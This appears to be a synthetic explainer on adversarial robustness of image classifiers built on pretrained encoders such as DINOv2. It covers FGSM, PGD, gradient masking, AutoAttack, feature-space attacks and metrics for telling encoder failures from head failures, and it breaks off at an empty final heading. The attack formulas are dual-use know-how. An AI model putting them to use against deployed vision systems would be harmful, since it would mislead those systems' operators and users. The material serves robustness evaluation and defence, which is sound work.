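# Telling apart adversarial weakness in a pretrained encoder and in the classifier head built on it

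## What are the representation and the head, and what does it mean to attack each?

Many image classifiers now consist of two parts that different people trained at different times. The larger part is a pretrained encoder, also called the backbone, which is a neural network $g$ that maps an image $x$ to a list of numbers $g(x)$, called the feature vector or representation. The smaller part is the head, which maps the feature vector to an answer for a particular task, such as naming the object in the picture. An attacker can often make such a classifier give a wrong answer by making a small, deliberately chosen change to the image, but the wrong answer alone does not show which part is at fault. The change may have moved the feature vector far from its original position, or only a short way into a region where the head gives another label. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to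 know which happened, because training a new head takes far less compute than training a new encoder.

Take DINOv2 ViT-S/14, the smallest of a family of vision encoders that Meta trained on images without labels. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, put it at 21 million parameters and 384 features. Suppose a developer wants it to tell ten kinds of object apart. A linear head for this job is a matrix $W$ with ten rows and 384 columns, and the whole model is

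$$f(x) = W g(x),$$

which yields ten scores, one per class. The highest score gives the label. $W$ holds 3,840 numbers, so the head is several thousand times smaller than the encoder under it.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) defines two common ways to fit such a model. In linear probing, the developer freezes the encoder and fits only $W$, by minimising a loss on labelled examples. In fine-tuning, gradient descent starts from the pretrained weights and updates the encoder and head together. Two linear probes on one encoder receive the same $g(x)$ for the same image, so if only one misclassifies it, the difference comes from the heads. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so the same comparison no longer isolates the head.

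### Why so many applications share one encoder

The main reason is to save computation. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder of 7 billion parameters, distilled it into a family of smaller ones and released them for use off the shelf. The paper emphasizes that the encoder can stay frozen, so one pass through it produces features that several tasks can use at once. Adding a task then takes little extra computation. The DINOv3 release included a head for ImageNet, the standard object-recognition dataset, only for the largest model, so *CanViT* (2026) supplies linear heads for five smaller ones. These were trained on stored feature vectors, without loading images or running the encoder again. All five matched or beat the best accuracy that the DINOv3 team had reported on one version of the ImageNet labels.

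Medical imaging groups work the same way. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes tests of the frozen 7-billion-parameter encoder with a small non-linear head, which has about 2.1 million parameters and takes 4,096 features as input. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) reports on light heads on a smaller frozen DINOv3 encoder. Classifying chest X-rays and classifying strokes are unrelated tasks, but anyone can download the encoders used for both.

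### Small changes, and how to count the damage

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. One of its experiments already combined a pretrained encoder with a separate head. The encoder was a network with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on YouTube images, and the head was a car detector fitted to its last-layer features without fine-tuning the encoder. Barely visible changes to photographs of cars made the detector miss the cars. The experiment shows that the combination failed, but not whether the weakness was in the encoder or the head.

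The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the attacker's change $\delta$, measured in a stated norm. The usual choice is the maximum norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models generally receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change each value independently, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them.

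*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for this kind of testing, fixes the budget at 8/255 for the small images of the CIFAR datasets and at 4/255 for ImageNet. The budget is meant to be too small to change what the picture shows. Figures obtained at different budgets or in different norms are not comparable.

Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every change within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general and, as Croce and colleagues note, NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so people report the share of images that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack breaks 500 of those. The reported robust accuracy is 40%, and the true figure can only be the same or lower, since a stronger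 attack might break some of the remaining 400.

### Two standard attacks

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's scores move away from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction.

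This works so well because many tiny changes add up. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the worst change within the budget is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, 150,528 inputs and weights all of size 0.01, the score rises by about 47. If the same changes have random signs, the score typically shifts by only about 0.12. This is roughly why a classifier can withstand noise but fail under an attack of the same size.

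Deep networks are not linear, so one step can overshoot or miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ puts the image back inside the budget after each step. In the maximum norm this just means clipping any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. (Implementations also keep values within the valid range of 0 to 1.) The attack usually begins from a random point within the budget.

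Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better. The clustering is decent evidence for small images, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. PGD also depends on its settings, and badly chosen steps, or too few of them, can make a model look more robust than it is. RobustBench uses four attacks for this reason.

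### What separates a task attack from a representation attack

It is easy to picture an attack on the representation as someone reaching into the model and editing the feature vector, and an attack on the head as someone tampering with $W$. Neither happens here. In both cases the attacker changes the image, the image passes through the encoder, and the features come out different. What differs is the quantity that the attacker tries to make large. A task attack raises the task loss:

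$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(W g(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

A representation attack leaves out both $W$ and $y$ and maximises the feature shift:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| g(x+\delta) - g(x) \big\|.$$

PGD can serve for either, with the feature distance put in place of the task loss.

Both attacks depend on $J$, the table of derivatives that shows how each feature responds to each colour value. By the chain rule, the task attack's gradient is $J^\top W^\top \nabla_s L$, where $s$ stands for the ten scores. For the representation attack, the gradient of half the squared feature distance is $J^\top (g(x+\delta) - g(x))$. Both attacks therefore exploit the encoder's sensitivity to its input. The head determines which directions in feature space matter for the task. In the running example, $W$ maps 384 features to ten scores, so at least 374 independent directions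 change no score. A representation attack can therefore use its whole budget on a large feature shift that never alters the label.

The two attacks also require different knowledge. A gradient-based task attack requires the encoder, the head, and a correct label or, if there isn't one, the model's own prediction on the clean image. Pulfer and colleagues point out that the resulting attack depends on that head and may not affect another task. A representation attack requires only the encoder. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) describes a worrying case in which the encoder is public, the classifier is private, and the attacker alters an image until its features resemble those of a chosen target. In the paper's example, the classifier labels pictures of cats as dogs even though the attacker has no access to it.

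Recent security papers treat this attacker as standard. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes the threat for video encoders. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) adds a harder condition, requiring the unseen classifier to output the specific wrong label the attacker chose. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) defines the attack by two conditions, which are that the features change, written here as $g(x) \ne g(x+\delta)$, and that the label changes as well. Taken literally, the feature condition rules out almost nothing, because nearly any change to an image alters its features a little. It is more useful to measure how far the features move and whether the head then changes its answer.

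An evaluator can know more than the attacker does. With access to both the encoder and the head, the evaluator can run both attacks, and can test the encoder alone by leaving the head out of the attack's objective.

### The extreme case, and the opposite one

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues turned the attack from the label to the features. They called the older kind label adversaries and their own feature adversaries. The method takes a source image $x$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, and looks for

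$$\min_{x'} \big\| g(x') - g(x_g) \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon,$$

so the altered image still looks like the source while its features approach those of the guide. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, treats this as the optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues with a hidden layer in place of the output.

In the 2016 conference version, Sabour and colleagues changed each colour value by up to 10 out of 255 and targeted the 4,096 features just below the output layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Across 100 random pairs of images, the network never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's label, although the optimisation used no labels. In a separate measurement with the same limit, the distance to the guide's features fell on average to 12% of its original value.

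When an altered image's features come that close to those of another object, replacing the head does little to help, since almost any head that labels the guide correctly will give the altered image the same label. This is a clear failure of the encoder, and training may not be the cause. The distance again fell to 12% with random orthonormal weights in place of the learned ones, and to 26% with ordinary random weights, which led Sabour and colleagues to suspect the architecture. However, CaffeNet differs somewhat from the modern case because it learned its features and its output layer together, from labels, whereas a public encoder is trained first and has heads added later.

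Head vulnerability, by contrast, means that the features move only modestly but the head turns that shift into a wrong label. Suppose an encoder gives a picture of a cat two features, (3, 1), and an attack moves them to (2.6, 1.4). Two linear heads, A and B, classify the picture from these same features. Head A predicts "cat" whenever the first feature exceeds the second, and head B predicts "cat" whenever the first exceeds 2.5 times the second. Both classify the clean picture correctly, though B does so narrowly (3 against 2.5). After the attack, A still predicts "cat" because 2.6 exceeds 1.4, but B predicts "dog" because 2.6 is less than 3.5.

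## Why can a single robust-accuracy figure not show which part failed?

Heads A and B gave different labels to the same attacked picture of a cat. Robust accuracy summarizes such outcomes over a whole test set, and changing only the head can move it from 100% to 0%. A slightly larger example shows this precisely and can be checked by hand.

### One encoder, three heads

Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and its encoder gives every cat picture the features (1, 0.5) and every dog picture the features (−1, −0.5). Within the budget, an attacker can shift the first feature by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 1, independently and in either direction. With two classes, only the difference between the two rows of $W$ affects the label, so we can describe a linear head by one pair of weights $(a, b)$. The score is $a$ times the first feature plus $b$ times the second, and the head predicts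 "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if negative.

Consider the heads (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). On clean cat pictures their scores are 1, 0.5 and 1.5. On clean dog pictures they are the same with a minus sign, so all three heads label every clean picture correctly. The attacker's best move against a cat is to push each feature in whichever direction lowers the score, which takes off $0.2|a| + |b|$. The worst-case scores are therefore

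$$1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \qquad 0.5 - 1 = -0.5, \qquad 1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3.$$

The results for dogs are the opposite, with robust accuracies of 100%, 0% and 100%, all on the same encoder. An evaluator who tested only (0, 1) would report 0% and might well conclude that the encoder is useless under attack.

Robust heads are common here. The worst-case score of a general head is $a + 0.5b - 0.2|a| - |b|$, which is positive exactly when $a$ is positive and $b$ lies between about $-0.53a$ and $1.6a$. Only a little under half of the directions that classify clean pictures perfectly meet this condition, so clean accuracy doesn't show which heads are robust.

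Now make the encoder worse, so that the attacker can shift the first feature by 1.5 instead of 0.2. The worst-case score becomes

$$a + 0.5b - 1.5|a| - |b| \;\le\; -0.5|a| - 0.5|b|,$$

because $a$ is never larger than $|a|$, nor $b$ than $|b|$. The right-hand side is negative for every head except (0, 0), which gives every picture a score of zero. No linear head of this form survives.

| Head | Clean score for a cat | Worst score, first feature shifts by 0.2 | Worst score, first feature shifts by 1.5 |
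|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 |

With the head (0, 1), both encoders give 100% clean accuracy, 0% robust accuracy and the same worst-case score, because this head ignores the feature in which the encoders differ. Changing the head's two weights can fully repair the model built on the better encoder, but no pair of weights helps with the worse one. An evaluator who sees only the scores from (0, 1) cannot tell which encoder the model uses.

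### Names for the two failures

It helps to have words for this. A *representation failure* is one that no head of the allowed kind can repair. A *head failure* is one that another head on the same encoder avoids. Write $R(h)$ for the robust accuracy of a head $h$ on a fixed encoder, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of allowed heads. The *head gap* measures the head failure:

$$\text{head gap}(h) = \max_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R(h') - R(h).$$

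The shortfall from 100% then splits into two parts, the head gap and whatever the best allowed head still gets wrong. With the head (0, 1), the better encoder has a head gap of 100 points and no representation failure. The worse encoder has a head gap of zero, and all 100 points are representation failure. (On real data both parts also include pictures that the model gets wrong without any attack.)

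This reference coined these names, and the quantities they describe depend on which heads are allowed. Suppose the developer may also choose a threshold other than zero. On the worse encoder, the rule "cat if the first feature exceeds 0.6" labels every clean picture correctly. Attacks on dogs fail against this rule because they can't raise a dog's first feature above 0.5, but attacks on cats still succeed. With equal numbers of each animal, the best robust accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, and the head (0, 1) now has a head gap of 50 points, although neither it nor the encoder has changed. More elaborate heads can't do better than 50%, because the attacker can move both a cat and a dog to the features (0, 0), and any head gives identical features the same label.

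The definitions apply to a test set, not to a single picture. A head that always answers "cat" is perfectly robust on any one picture of a cat, so for one picture alone every failure would count as a head failure. An evaluator can demonstrate a head failure by finding one better head, but must rule out every allowed head to demonstrate a representation failure. Ruling them all out took one line of algebra with two features, and it is much harder with 384.

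Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, in effect ran the three-heads example on real networks. They took image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images instead of clean ones), froze everything below the last layer, and fitted a fresh linear head to clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3 in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), robust accuracy was 22.85% with the original head and 8.71% with the fresh one. The fresh head's measured head gap is therefore about 14 points. Its true gap may be larger, since an untried head might be more robust than the original.

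The gap was far smaller in other settings, at about 1 point for the CIFAR-10 network trained and attacked at a budget of 0.5, and 4.4 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a budget of 3. "Failure" may also be too harsh a word for the fresh head's behavior. In the CIFAR-10 case with the 14-point gap, it raised clean accuracy from 59.25% to 67.69%, and a developer who doesn't expect attacks would prefer it. The head gap doesn't account for this difference in clean accuracy.

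The 22.85% is also only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since it was measured with 20 steps of PGD, and the head itself sometimes causes such an attack to fail.

### A head that stalls the attack

Multiplying every entry of $W$ by 1,000 scales all the scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. No predicted label changes on any picture, clean or attacked, and the true robust accuracy doesn't change either. The measured robust accuracy can still jump.

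The trouble lies in the loss that PGD usually follows. The softmax function turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The derivative of this loss is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the correct class's score and $p_i$ with respect to any other score. If the model is nearly certain of the correct label, all of these are close to zero. That alone does no harm, since PGD in the maximum norm uses only the sign of the gradient. But standard 32-bit arithmetic turns any number below about $10^{-45}$ into exactly zero, and zero has no sign.

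Scaling the head on the better encoder from (0, 1) to (0, 1000) gives a clean cat a score of 500 and makes the probability of "dog" $e^{-500}$, or roughly $10^{-217}$. The computed gradient is zero, so an attack that starts from the clean picture never moves. The evaluator records 100% for a head whose true robust accuracy is 0%. Starting PGD from a random point inside the budget helps little on real images, because random changes shift the scores much less than chosen ones.

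Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Either the encoder or the head can cause it. Masking by the head matters here because it makes the whole model look robust, even if the encoder isn't.

An early case was the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It trained a network with its scores divided by a large constant $T$, the temperature, then trained a second network the same way on the first one's output probabilities. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes the method as essentially a reconfiguration of the last layer. Gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$, which the 2015 paper presented as reduced sensitivity to the input.

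*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) instead attributes distillation's apparent robustness to numerical rounding. The second network is trained with its scores divided by $T$ but runs without that division, so its scores are about $T$ times too large. At $T = 100$, the absolute values of the scores summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. An older attack, L-BFGS, stopped making progress because its gradients had rounded to zero. Dividing the scores by $T$ again prevents the rounding. Distillation also retrains the encoder, but this division doesn't change any predicted label, so the attack's failure was not evidence of robustness.

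### Losses that ignore the scale

Carlini and Wagner also offered a way around the softmax, which is to attack the scores directly. In the form that evaluators now commonly use, the loss is

$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \ne y} s_i - s_y,$$

the best wrong score minus the correct one. It becomes positive exactly when the label changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, objected that this quantity still grows with the scale of the scores, so that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients as well. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another name for the scores):

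$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{s_y - \max_{i \ne y} s_i}{s_{\pi_1} - s_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $s_{\pi_1}$ and $s_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, so the loss needs at least three classes. Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out. Suppose the correct class scores 6 and the other two score 4 and 1. The cross-entropy is 0.13, CW is −2 and DLR is −0.4. If we multiply every score by 100, the cross-entropy rounds to zero and CW becomes −200, but DLR stays at −0.4.

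The effect is easy to find in published models. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of robustness. In their main evaluation, the classifier's robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD using the cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% when the same algorithm used a targeted version of the DLR loss. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own estimate was not inflated in this way. Anyone can easily check for the problem by dividing $W$ by a few different constants and repeating the attack, because a sound measurement shouldn't depend on the constant.

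PGD with cross-entropy usually overestimates robust accuracy by a few points, but the error can be much larger. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several losses under 100 steps of PGD. For the same Atzmon classifier, cross-entropy gave 79.12% and CW gave 40.07%, a difference of about 39 points. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models tested in the maximum norm, the cross-entropy figure exceeded the best known estimate by 1 to 8 points, mostly by 2 to 3.5. Yu and colleagues trace the problem to floating-point error. Their remedy keeps cross-entropy but rescales the scores at every step, using the gap between the top two, which brings the Atzmon figure down to 40.12%. Their theoretically optimal scaling improves on a simpler fixed rule by no more than 0.2 points on any model, so most of the benefit seems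 to come from rescaling itself rather than from the exact scale used.

### What evaluators run now

The usual solution is to use more than one loss. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which Yu and colleagues call the de facto standard. RobustBench uses the same four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and only the model's outputs. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

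AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported for 48 of 49 models without random components, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Square Attack can also help detect gradient masking. It needs no gradients, so it should normally be weaker than PGD, and a stronger result suggests masking. The Atzmon classifier's robust accuracy was 47.99% under Square Attack, compared with 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack. A model by Pang and colleagues, which compares features with a fixed prototype for each class, had a robust accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under targeted DLR. Scale may not fully explain that model's results, but cross-entropy was clearly the wrong loss to attack it with.

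Evaluators should also say which version of AutoAttack they ran. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) uses the name for a set of attacks with untargeted DLR and FAB, and treats the targeted set as a separate version. Targeting can make a large difference. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR and 35.93% under the targeted form.

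Even AutoAttack can be too weak for an unusual model. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) check any attack by swapping the head. For each test picture, they make random altered copies, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge. They pass the copies through the frozen encoder and fit a new linear head that separates the two groups perfectly. Each copy at the edge is then a known adversarial example for the new head. If an attack can't find one, it is too weak, and its failure on the original model is little evidence of robustness. They also rescale the new head to match the old head's range of scores, because otherwise the swap might remove the masking that the test should detect.

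The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. In one case, the original attack found the planted weakness on only 4% of images. Correcting a coding error and running the attack for more steps reduced that defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so it does not catch every flaw.

All of this makes the robust-accuracy figure more trustworthy, but the figure still doesn't show whether the encoder or the head failed. In the example, an attack through the head (0, 1) gives 0% robust accuracy on both encoders, however strong the attack is.

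### What the confusion costs

A developer who mistakes a head failure for a representation failure may retrain the entire encoder when retraining a few thousand weights in the head would have been enough. Some repairs need no retraining at all. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) splits a trained predictor into a robust and a non-robust part, and discards the less robust features when the model runs. In the example, dropping the second feature changes the head from (1, 1) to (1, 0) and raises its worst-case score from 0.3 to 0.8. This doesn't help with the worse encoder, because the attacker can push either feature past zero.

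The opposite mistake is to call an encoder safe because it did well on one task. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) fitted linear heads for three tasks to each of two adversarially trained encoders in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, whose theorem covers the two-feature example as a special case. With the encoder trained on ImageNet, the attack raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.14 on Intel Image (landscape and street photographs), 4.14 on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). With the encoder trained on CIFAR-100, the rises were 0.47, 0.74 and 0.8. Someone who tested only on Intel Image would pick the ImageNet encoder as more robust, though it does far worse than the CIFAR-100 encoder on Fashion-MNIST.

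## How is a representation attacked, and the damage scored, without a head or labels?

The result of a representation attack doesn't depend on one head, but it is harder to score. A task attack succeeds when it changes the predicted label. Without a head there is no predicted label, so the evaluator has to decide how large a feature shift counts as damage.

### The attack, step by step

With a feature distance $d$ as its objective, PGD starts from a randomly altered image and repeats its usual step for a fixed number of rounds:

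$$x^0 = x + u, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(g(x^t), g(x)))\big),$$

where $u$ adds a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each colour value, and $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ are the step size and the projection, as before. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call this U-PGD, for unsupervised PGD.

Unlike a task attack, which can start from the clean image, an attack that maximizes feature distance needs noise added to its starting point. At the clean image, the squared distance is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, and the plain Euclidean distance isn't differentiable.

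Suppose the image is a single number, $x = 0.5$, and the encoder is $g(x) = x^2$, so the clean feature is 0.25. The budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.04. From a random start of 0.52, the distance from the clean feature grows as $x$ increases, so the attack moves to 0.56 and then 0.60. The next step would reach 0.64, so the projection returns it to 0.60, where the feature is 0.36 and the shift is 0.11. From a start of 0.48, the attack decreases $x$ and stops at 0.40, where the shift is only 0.09. Both runs followed the gradient correctly, but only the first found the largest shift, so it helps to restart the attack several times and keep the best result.

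Pulfer and colleagues print a version that starts from the clean image and lowers the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features. That similarity is at its maximum on the clean image, so its gradient there is zero, and the printed steps would never change the image. The attack does work in their experiments, presumably because rounding error, or noise that the printed steps omit, moves the image away from this starting point.

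The targeted form pulls the features towards those of another input $x_j$. It reverses the sign of the step and measures the distance to the target:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t}\, d(g(x^t), g(x_j)))\big).$$

Sabour and colleagues posed this problem for their feature adversaries, and PGD solves it here. The untargeted attack shows how far the features can move in any direction, and the targeted attack shows whether they can reach a particular point.

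Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) describe a typical recent setup in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*. They used the Euclidean distance, a uniform random start and 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this attack cut the accuracy of a linear head on DINOv2 ViT-S/14 from 94% to 1%. Accuracy fell less with the larger ViT-B/14 on STL10, another set of photographs, from 99% to 20%.

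Researchers have applied the method to videos and tissue images as well as ordinary photographs. *From Pretrain to Pain* includes tests on 24 video tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a perturbation built by minimising the cosine similarity on one tissue-image encoder, UNI2-h, and tested on seven encoders.

### Which distance, and between which features?

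Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. An attack that doubles a feature vector from (3, 1) to (6, 2) moves it a Euclidean distance of about 3.2, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 1. A linear head $W$ with no added constants would double every score and keep the label, so cosine similarity is the more useful measure here.

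The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance doesn't matter when an encoder rescales every feature vector to length 1, as many do. Then $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$, so both measures rank any set of shifts the same way. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for two scores built on these distances, so they report only one.

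Cosine similarity has its own weakness because it depends on where zero lies. Suppose an encoder adds 100 to the first feature of every picture, giving a cat (101, 0.5) and a dog (99, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is 0.99995. Subtracting the mean, (100, 0), leaves (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), whose similarity is −1. Pulfer and colleagues found that several encoders have mean features far from zero, so they subtract the mean over a set of training images before computing the cosine.

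Centring made little difference to the attack itself. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point for three of the four encoders tested, including DINOv2 ViT-B (from 0.4% to 0.2%). Accuracy fell further, from 9.2% to 6.2%, for MAE, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

Centring matters more for reading a score. Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran a targeted attack on a larger MAE encoder without centring. After five steps, the median cosine similarity to the target was already 0.99, but 80.6% of the original Euclidean distance remained. This is probably because all of this encoder's features share a large common part, which gives any two pictures a cosine similarity close to 1.

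With a vision transformer, the attacker also chooses which output vectors to target. The model cuts an image into patches and produces one vector per patch, called a patch token, plus one for the whole image, called the class token. Kowalczuk and colleagues attack the class token for classification and the patch tokens for tasks that need an answer at every pixel. Pulfer and colleagues compared the options on DINOv2 ViT-S/14, limiting the root-mean-square change in pixel values to about 2.5 levels out of 255. They measured classification by accuracy, and segmentation (labelling every pixel) by how well the predicted and true regions overlap.

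| Features attacked | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Both | 2.0% | 13.3% |

Attacking the patch tokens did more harm, even to classification, than attacking the class token, although it changed the class token less. The class token's cosine similarity with its clean value was −0.3 under the patch-token attack and −0.8 under the class-token attack. The greater harm may be partly because the classification head also takes the patch tokens as input. An evaluator who looked only at the class token would have wrongly ranked the class-token attack as more harmful.

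The attack's effect also depends on which layer it targets. Accuracy was 7.5% in a separate run that targeted the class token of the last of the 12 layers, 91.1% when the attack targeted the sixth layer, and 27.1% when it targeted the third. Pulfer and colleagues do not explain the weak results in the middle layers.

### A distance has no natural unit

Suppose an attack shifts an encoder's features by 0.57 on average. This could be a large shift or a trivial one. If a developer multiplies every feature by 10 and divides every entry of $W$ by 10, the scores don't change:

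$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}W\Big)\big(10\,g(x)\big) = W g(x).$$

Every prediction on clean and attacked images stays the same, but the measured shift is now 5.7. Raw distances therefore can't rank two encoders that different teams trained. The adversarial sensitivity score, an average of the largest shift found for each input, has the same problem unless the encoders share a scale.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska avoid this problem by comparing the shift with the distances between ordinary pictures. In their formulas, $\hat{x}$ is picture $x$ after an untargeted attack, and $\hat{x}_i^{\to j}$ is picture $x_i$ after a targeted attack towards $x_j$.

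The *universal quantile* is the share of random pairs of clean pictures whose features lie no further apart than the attack has moved them:

$$q = P_{x', x''}\big[d(g(x'), g(x'')) \le d(g(\hat{x}), g(x))\big].$$

A value of 65% means that the attack moved one picture's features at least as far as the distance between the members of 65% of random pairs. For targeted attacks the *relative quantile*, which despite its name is a ratio, gives the share of the original distance that remains:

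$$\frac{d(g(\hat{x}_i^{\to j}), g(x_j))}{d(g(x_i), g(x_j))}.$$

Zero means that the altered picture has exactly the target's features, and 1 means that it has come no closer.

Both are global comparisons, and pictures can lie closer together in some regions of feature space than in others. The *breakaway risk* takes this into account. It is the probability that the attacked picture ends up nearer to a randomly chosen other picture than to its own original:

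$$P_{x, x'}\big[d(g(\hat{x}), g(x')) < d(g(\hat{x}), g(x))\big].$$

These probabilities look small because each refers to one random picture. At a risk of 0.25%, an average of 250 out of 100,000 other pictures still lie nearer to the attacked features than the original does. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report *nearest-neighbour accuracy*, the share of attacked pictures whose nearest clean picture in the whole dataset is their original.

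The *overlap risk* concerns two pictures that the attacker alters towards each other. Let $a(o, t)$ be the altered version of $o$ whose features come closest to those of $t$. The risk is

$$P_{x, x'}\big[d(g(x), g(a(x', x))) < d(g(x), g(a(x, x')))\big],$$

the probability that the altered $x'$ comes closer to the clean $x$ than the altered $x$ does. This is easiest to see with one feature. Put $x$ at 0 and $x'$ at 1, and let the attacker move each by up to $r$. The altered $x'$ reaches $1 - r$ and the altered $x$ reaches $r$, so the condition holds when $r$ is more than 0.5, exactly when the two ranges cross. With many features the condition is only an indication that they do.

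The *adversarial margin* measures by how much two pictures overlap or stay apart:

$$\frac{d(g(x_i), g(\hat{x}_j^{\to i})) - d(g(x_i), g(\hat{x}_i^{\to j}))}{d(g(x_i), g(x_j))}.$$

In the example, the margin is $1 - 2r$, so it is 0.4 when $r$ is 0.3 and −0.2 when $r$ is 0.6. A negative margin means overlap.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska give three reasons for not allowing even nearly identical pictures to overlap: such pairs are rare in a varied dataset, nobody can say which pictures are similar without choosing a task, and an imperceptibly altered picture should still be closer to its original than to anything else. The last is a reasonable requirement for an encoder, but a classifier that confuses one picture of a cat with another still labels it correctly.

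### What these measures leave out

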